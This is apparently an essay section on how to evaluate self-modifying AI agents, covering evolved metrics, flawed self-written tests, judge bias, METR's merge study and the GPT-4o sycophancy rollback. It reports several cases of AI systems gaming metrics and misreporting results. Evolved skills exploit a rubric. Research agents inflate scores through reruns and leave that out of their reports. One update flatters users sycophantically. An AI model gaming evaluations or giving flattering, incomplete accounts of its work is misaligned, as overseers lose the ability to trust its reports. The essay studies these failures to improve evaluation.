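*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that improves an agent's skills without changing the model's weights. It also evolves the metric used to decide which skills to keep. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw, so people can read what it checks, which they can't do with a single score from a language model. Double Ratchet starts from ten anchor examples, whereas the Red Queen Gödel Machine had 100 for selecting its proof graders.

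Three things constrain the metric:

- It must agree with ten reference examples whose quality is known.
- On outputs without labels, it must stay close to the consensus.
- A second set of reference examples, which the metric never reads during its evolution, serves as an audit.

To test this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the same skill-improving loop on short programming problems, database queries and written reports, replacing the evolved metric with ground truth or the best available rubric. Double Ratchet, using the evolved metric, kept 88% to 110% of the held-out gain from this comparison loop. If the comparison loop raised a score by 10 points, Double Ratchet would raise it by 8.8 to 11. Figures above 100% probably reflect noise more than an evolved metric that is better than the ground truth or rubric.

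The evolved skills learned to exploit the rubric on the reports, which had no ground truth. The system found this fault in its own metric only with help from a separate judge outside the loop, and changing one detector fixed it. A judge that knew what the task required then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

### How self-generated tests fail

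#### Invalid tests

A test can have a wrong expected answer, or the code that runs it can be broken. In the CURE experiments, almost three quarters of the tests that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote before training were wrong or unusable. A loop that treats failures as evidence of difficulty will classify such tests as hard.

*MetaBench-Harness* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes its own tasks harder from round to round. In the first round on programming problems, Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 0.300 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.258, because of faults in the evaluator. The system detected the faults and repaired the evaluator before raising the difficulty further. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.785 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.396. The first scores had made the models look almost equal, although Claude Sonnet 5 was much better on these tasks.

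Running each new test on a known correct solution catches many invalid tests. Where no such solution exists, a sudden fall in every model's score is a reason to check the test before concluding that the models got worse.

#### Blind spots that author and solver share

Suppose a model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year. It writes a program that returns 29 days for February 1900 and a test that checks for 29. The program passes, and even many more tests from the same model would probably not reveal the mistake.

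The risk is greatest when there are no known answers. *CoSPlay* (2026) has a model write several programs and several tests. It treats a test as reliable if many programs pass it, and a program as reliable if it passes many reliable tests. Another step is meant to break up agreement between a program and a test that share a mistake. This can work if some of the other programs are right, but if all of them contain the leap-year error, the data contain no evidence against it.

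Using different models for the two roles may help. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that catch a second model's bugs, while the second learns to pass them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. But models that learned from similar data can share a false belief, so a few answers from outside the system are a better safeguard than a second model.

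#### Cycling

If each version only has to beat the one before it, the search can cycle. Version B can beat A, C can beat B, and A can beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each replacement looks like progress, but after three rounds the system is back at version A.

Kumar and colleagues counted such triplets among their Core War champions. When each new warrior faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of cycles fell by 77%. The equivalent for a self-modifying agent is to keep old tests and opponents in the selection set and compare each candidate with several earlier versions. This requires more test runs and comparisons as the list grows, and in Core War it did not eliminate every cycle.

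#### Drift towards easy tests

A test writer rewarded when correct programs pass can succeed by writing tests that every program passes. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried such a reward, worth 1 if all correct solutions passed and 0 otherwise. After training, incorrect solutions passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones. With CURE's reward, which also depends on catching incorrect solutions, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%.

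Double Ratchet failed more completely when Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the safeguards tied to its reference examples. The metric stopped detecting anything of substance, so an agent could easily get a perfect score.

Anchors reduce this drift but don't always prevent it. The DeepSWE reviewers stayed lenient through several replacements, even though each new one had scored better on the anchor, because the best of several poor reviewers is still poor. A developer should therefore check how often a judge rejects work known to be bad, as well as whether it beats the previous judge.

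#### A judge that favors its own style

AI judges tend to give higher scores to text like their own. Earlier studies cited by Iacob and colleagues found that this *self-preference* is related to a model's ability to recognize its own writing and persists even when the judge's own answer is worse. In a self-improving system, the agent and the judge often run on the same model, so selection can push the agent further towards the style the judge prefers.

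The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator baseline accepted 45% of human-written papers and between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the writer. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues added an adversarial objective. Whenever a new reviewer replaced an old one, the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted went into a pool, and the next generation of reviewers earned points for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

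Q = ½ p₊ + ¼ p₋ + ¼ r

where p₊ is its accuracy on human papers that a conference accepted, p₋ is its accuracy on human papers that a conference rejected, and r is the share of the pool that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither shortcut pays.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers from the two writers that evolved in the same run. It was also less accurate than the baseline's reviewer, agreeing with 80% of conference decisions rather than 88%. The conference had accepted 50 of the 100 human papers in the test, and the figures imply that the evolved reviewer rejected 19 of those 50.

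Equal acceptance rates for AI-written and human-written papers show equal treatment only if the papers are equally good. Equal rates would favor the AI-written papers if they were worse and penalize them if they were better. The pool can't be used to compare their quality, because every AI-written paper in it counts as one that should be rejected.

Another check is to repeat the evaluation with a judge built on a different model. *Autorubric* (2026) used a rubric to improve an agent's instructions for writing reviews, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written reviews, the improved instructions still raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.74, though expert-written instructions scored slightly higher, at 0.78. The gain was therefore not entirely specific to one grader. But the two models may share a preference, and ruling that out requires human readers. No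 human expert has assessed the Red Queen Gödel Machine's papers.

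## Human evaluation kept outside the loop

Held-out human evaluation means that people judge the system a search has produced, and nobody uses their verdicts to choose between candidates. That last condition matters because human verdicts have errors of their own, which a search can exploit like those of any other grader. Write the score that people give a candidate as

H = Q + B + noise

Q is the quality the developer cares about. B is whatever sways the judges without adding to that quality, such as a confident tone.

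Suppose a search chooses among 16 candidates whose Q and B vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, and uses enough human ratings that noise is negligible. The standard deviation of H is then √2, or 1.41. The best of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's H is 2.5 points above the mean, and half of that comes from B. New judges with the same tastes will overrate the winner just as much, so asking more people won't reveal the error. When people play no part in selection, the search doesn't directly favor a higher B, though it may still do so by accident if it is guided by an AI judge whose scores reflect the same tastes.

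A developer can also end up selecting by a panel's verdicts, by showing it each finished system and rerunning the search after every rejection. If the panel wrongly approves 5% of worthless systems, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such systems will pass. Sending the panel's comments back to the proposer causes a similar problem. If a system chooses its judges by their agreement with human marks, as the one built by Iacob and colleagues does, the same marks can't serve as the final check.

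### METR's merge study

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether people who maintain a codebase would accept changes that pass automated tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

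The AI-written changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which had modified itself. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. They decided whether to merge it into the project's main code or ask for corrections.

METR counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would reject. This probably introduced little error, because in a small check of 27 issues, maintainers found only one where the tests had failed a valid change.

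Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the merge rate was 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7).

#### The correction for noise

Those figures are adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The projects had accepted all 47 human-written changes, but the reviewers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

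The correction is exact if reviewers approve 68% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and no bad ones. If they also approve 10% of bad changes, a raw rate of 34% means that (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, of the changes were good. The 68% comes from 47 reviews, which gives it a 95% range of roughly 55% to 81%. Across that range, the correction would turn a raw 34% into anything from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

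Reviewers also estimated, as a percentage, how far each change had progressed towards something they would merge. They rated about 85% of the human-written changes at 80% or more. When METR counted 80% progress as a pass, instead of using the reviewers' final yes-or-no decisions, the AI-written changes still scored roughly half as high as they did under automated grading.

#### Why maintainers said no

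Reviewers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught the first two faults, but code quality is mostly outside what the benchmark tries to measure.

The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where a passing change didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. An acceptance rule based on tests would have detected little of that improvement, since the two models had 60 and 63 passing changes for maintainers to review.

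#### What the gap means for comparing versions

An automated score can be too high and still rank two versions correctly. If maintainers would reject half of the passing changes from both the incumbent and the candidate, the better version still scores higher. The gap between the automated score and maintainers' judgment does more harm if it grows as agents improve, because part of each measured gain is then false.

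METR found only weak evidence of this. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn merge rates rose faster than automated scores. The study was also too small to compare successive models by their merge rates. With about 60 reviewed changes per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 points.

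The difference in level is much clearer. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

#### Limits, and a newer benchmark

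The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after feedback. METR thinks better prompting or a round of comments could fix many of the faults, and doesn't present the results as a limit on what the models can do. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the human-written changes. They also ignored missing tests, which favored the agents.

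The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker of METR, who worked on the study, argued that even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 agents. The nearest equivalent is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers set out their requirements for merging a change as tests and criteria for an AI judge. Each task took over 40 hours to prepare. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

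In one task, an agent had to send every warning through a new function. Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function but wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The program behaved correctly, but the warning would split in two if someone later changed where the function sends its output. Opus 4.8's code therefore failed the maintainer's criteria.

This benchmark captures maintainers' standards better than ordinary tests do, but no maintainer looks at the new code. A self-modifying system that used the score to select its modifications could learn to satisfy the written criteria without meeting the standards behind them.

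### Judging research

A self-modifying system that redesigns its own training would be doing research, where success is harder to define than it is for a bug fix. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call *shadow evaluations*. They took a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of the original paper, who knew the question well, then reviewed the agent's paper.

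Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents abandoned these ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer objected that a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model don't show that none exists.

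The experiment also allows a comparison between AI reviewers and the human experts. An AI subagent reviewed each draft from the finished document alone, and the agents could consult three outside reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same faults as the experts. But it usually gave a "weak reject" where the experts gave a clear one, and it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right, and we can't tell from these results whether AI reviewers can distinguish good research from bad.

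The human reviewers judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The low scores, specific objections and published materials make bias an unlikely explanation for the rejections, but a closer verdict would have been hard to trust.

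#### Write-ups that overstated the gains

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that had a numerical target. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. They changed another model's training, and therefore its weights, while their own weights stayed fixed. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

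Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. That figure fell to 15% after excluding gains that broke the task's rules and accounting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents' reports gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and their logs show that they recognized this would inflate the scores, an effect known as the winner's curse. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both agents described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

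Someone who judged only the reports could easily have approved both methods. The researchers found the problem because they also read the logs and checked the results. Human judges of a self-modified agent likewise need to see the raw results and the number of attempts, as well as the agent's own account.

Newer models do better on some ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and research planning, by the standards its staff expect of people. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

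### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of human judgments disagreeing about changed weights is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's staff made the update, so it was not self-modification, but they faced the same decision as with a self-modified model, which is whether to replace the existing one.

The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the results of each check before the release.

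| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good, but none used in the release decision measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

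OpenAI used users' opinions both to train the update and to test it. The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial before release relied on similar evidence, including thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If people tend to reward agreement, training would increase agreement and the trial would record the result as a success, even if its users were new.

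The expert testers were a more independent check, and they noticed something that the numbers didn't show. That doesn't prove that a developer should always follow their judgment, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out well. Blocking every update that made testers uneasy might also block many improvements.

Afterwards, OpenAI made several changes or promised them:

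- It would treat problems of behavior, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.
- It was adding tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

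OpenAI also found that each part of the update had looked beneficial by itself, another example of changes that each pass evaluation but cause harm when combined.

### Is human judgment the true standard?

A good argument for treating people's verdicts as final is that an AI system is supposed to be useful to people, and automated tests are attempts to predict what people would approve. So when a test and a careful person disagree, it seems natural to assume the test is wrong.

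This works for some questions, such as whether a project's maintainers are willing to look after a piece of code, which is largely up to them. But they can be wrong about whether the code makes a program faster.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, collected 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make public software run faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of those they had decided on. The researchers reran 30 of the merged changes. By their criteria, 18 delivered the promised improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

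One agent reported cutting a calculation in a scheduling program from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change and merged it within 70 minutes, and neither reported rerunning the measurement. Their approval is little evidence for the agent's claim, though the claim may well be true.

Maintainers' decisions followed reputation more closely than evidence. They merged between 31% and 37% of changes from agents with little success in a project, and 70% from agents with a good record there. They were no more likely to merge changes that came with tests. An agent's record is a poor guide to whether it is still as good after a modification, though it may be reasonable for a busy maintainer to rely on it. Held-out evaluation should hide which version produced the work.

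#### Disagreement

Two qualified people often reach different verdicts. In METR's study, reviewers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt.

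Using more judges can average out noise in their ratings, but averaging also hides disagreements that reflect different values. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. A version that 55% of people prefer may be much worse for the other 45%, so an evaluation should report results for different groups of users as well as the average.

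#### Persuasion by fluent output

People can also mistake good presentation for good work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. Most of their conditions for spending time on an AI-written change were sensible, such as a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence that the change works, and a person who answers questions and takes responsibility for it. But an agent could satisfy several of them by writing a better description of the same code. Reviewers may also judge work differently if they know an AI wrote it, which is another reason to hide its origin.

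One precaution is to have judges use the result before they read the agent's explanation. Another is to include some polished work with known faults and count how often judges approve it. METR used human-written changes to measure how often reviewers reject work that deserves to pass, but the correction for noise assumes that reviewers never approve work that should fail.

#### Work beyond the judges' skill

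Judges need a way to recognize a good answer, which is why the ProcessBench annotators worked with reference solutions. Kirgis and colleagues instead chose judges who had already studied the question for months, but this is possible only for questions that someone has already worked on.

As agents improve, more of their work will be too hard for a person to judge by reading it. People can still test parts of it, for example by measuring a program's speed or running a proof through a proof checker. The test then provides most of the evidence, and the person decides whether it checks the right thing.

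### The cost of a reliable verdict

A common design shows people an answer from each version and asks which they prefer. If the versions are equally good, the candidate should win 50% of the time. Let p be its true share. The number of comparisons needed to tell p from 50% is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 limits the chance of missing a real preference to 20%, which are the usual error rates. For p = 0.55, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring gives about 780 comparisons. Detecting a 60% preference takes only about 194.

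At ten minutes each, 780 comparisons take 130 hours. Judging all 80 candidates in a search of the Darwin Gödel Machine's length would take 10,400 hours. If judges have no preference half the time and the developer sets those answers aside, the study needs about 1,560 comparisons. The formula also assumes that each comparison is independent. If ten people judge each of 78 tasks, the developer still gets 780 answers but learns much less about how the versions compare on other tasks.

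Skilled reviewers are harder to find than computing power, and the agents add to their workload. Rahman and colleagues point out that AI has made code easier to write without making it equally easy to review.

Keeping people outside the loop makes the cost easier to bear, because they judge only a few finished versions. A practical evaluation might go like this:

1. Let automated tests guide the whole search, then fix the final version.
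2. Choose new tasks, the number of comparisons and the criterion for success before anyone sees a result.
3. Compare the final version with the one that the search started from. Their difference should be larger than that between two successive versions, so it takes fewer comparisons to detect.
4. Hide which version produced each answer, put the answers in random order, and include some work of known quality.
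5. Report the result whatever it is, and use new tasks and new judges for the next evaluation.

New judges won't remove a bias that most people share, so the developer should also measure anything that doesn't depend on opinion, such as speed or the number of correct answers.

The table compares human judges with the automated graders from earlier sections.

| Grader | What it detects | What it misses | Cost | How a candidate can game it |
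|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward models | Where reasoning goes wrong, including behind a right answer | Missing work, and errors in unfamiliar kinds of solution | Many labels for training, then little per score unless the model writes out its checks | Leave out difficult steps, divide the work differently, or adopt a style that the model overrates |
| Regression suites | Loss of abilities that the tests cover | Untested abilities, slow declines, and old mistakes recorded as correct | Low for ordinary code, but many repeated runs when an agent's output varies | Fit the particular tests, or get easier ones written during repair |
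| Self-generated tests and judges | New weaknesses, after fixed tests have become too easy | Mistakes that the author of the test shares with the agent | Computing time, plus some trusted examples | Produce easy tests, or write in the judge's preferred style |
| Human judges outside the loop | Faults that nobody wrote a test for, and whether people want the result | Small differences, facts that need measurement, and faults beyond the judges' skill | Hours of skilled work for each version, and about 780 comparisons to detect a 55% preference | Flatter the judges, sound confident, or leave failed attempts out of the report |
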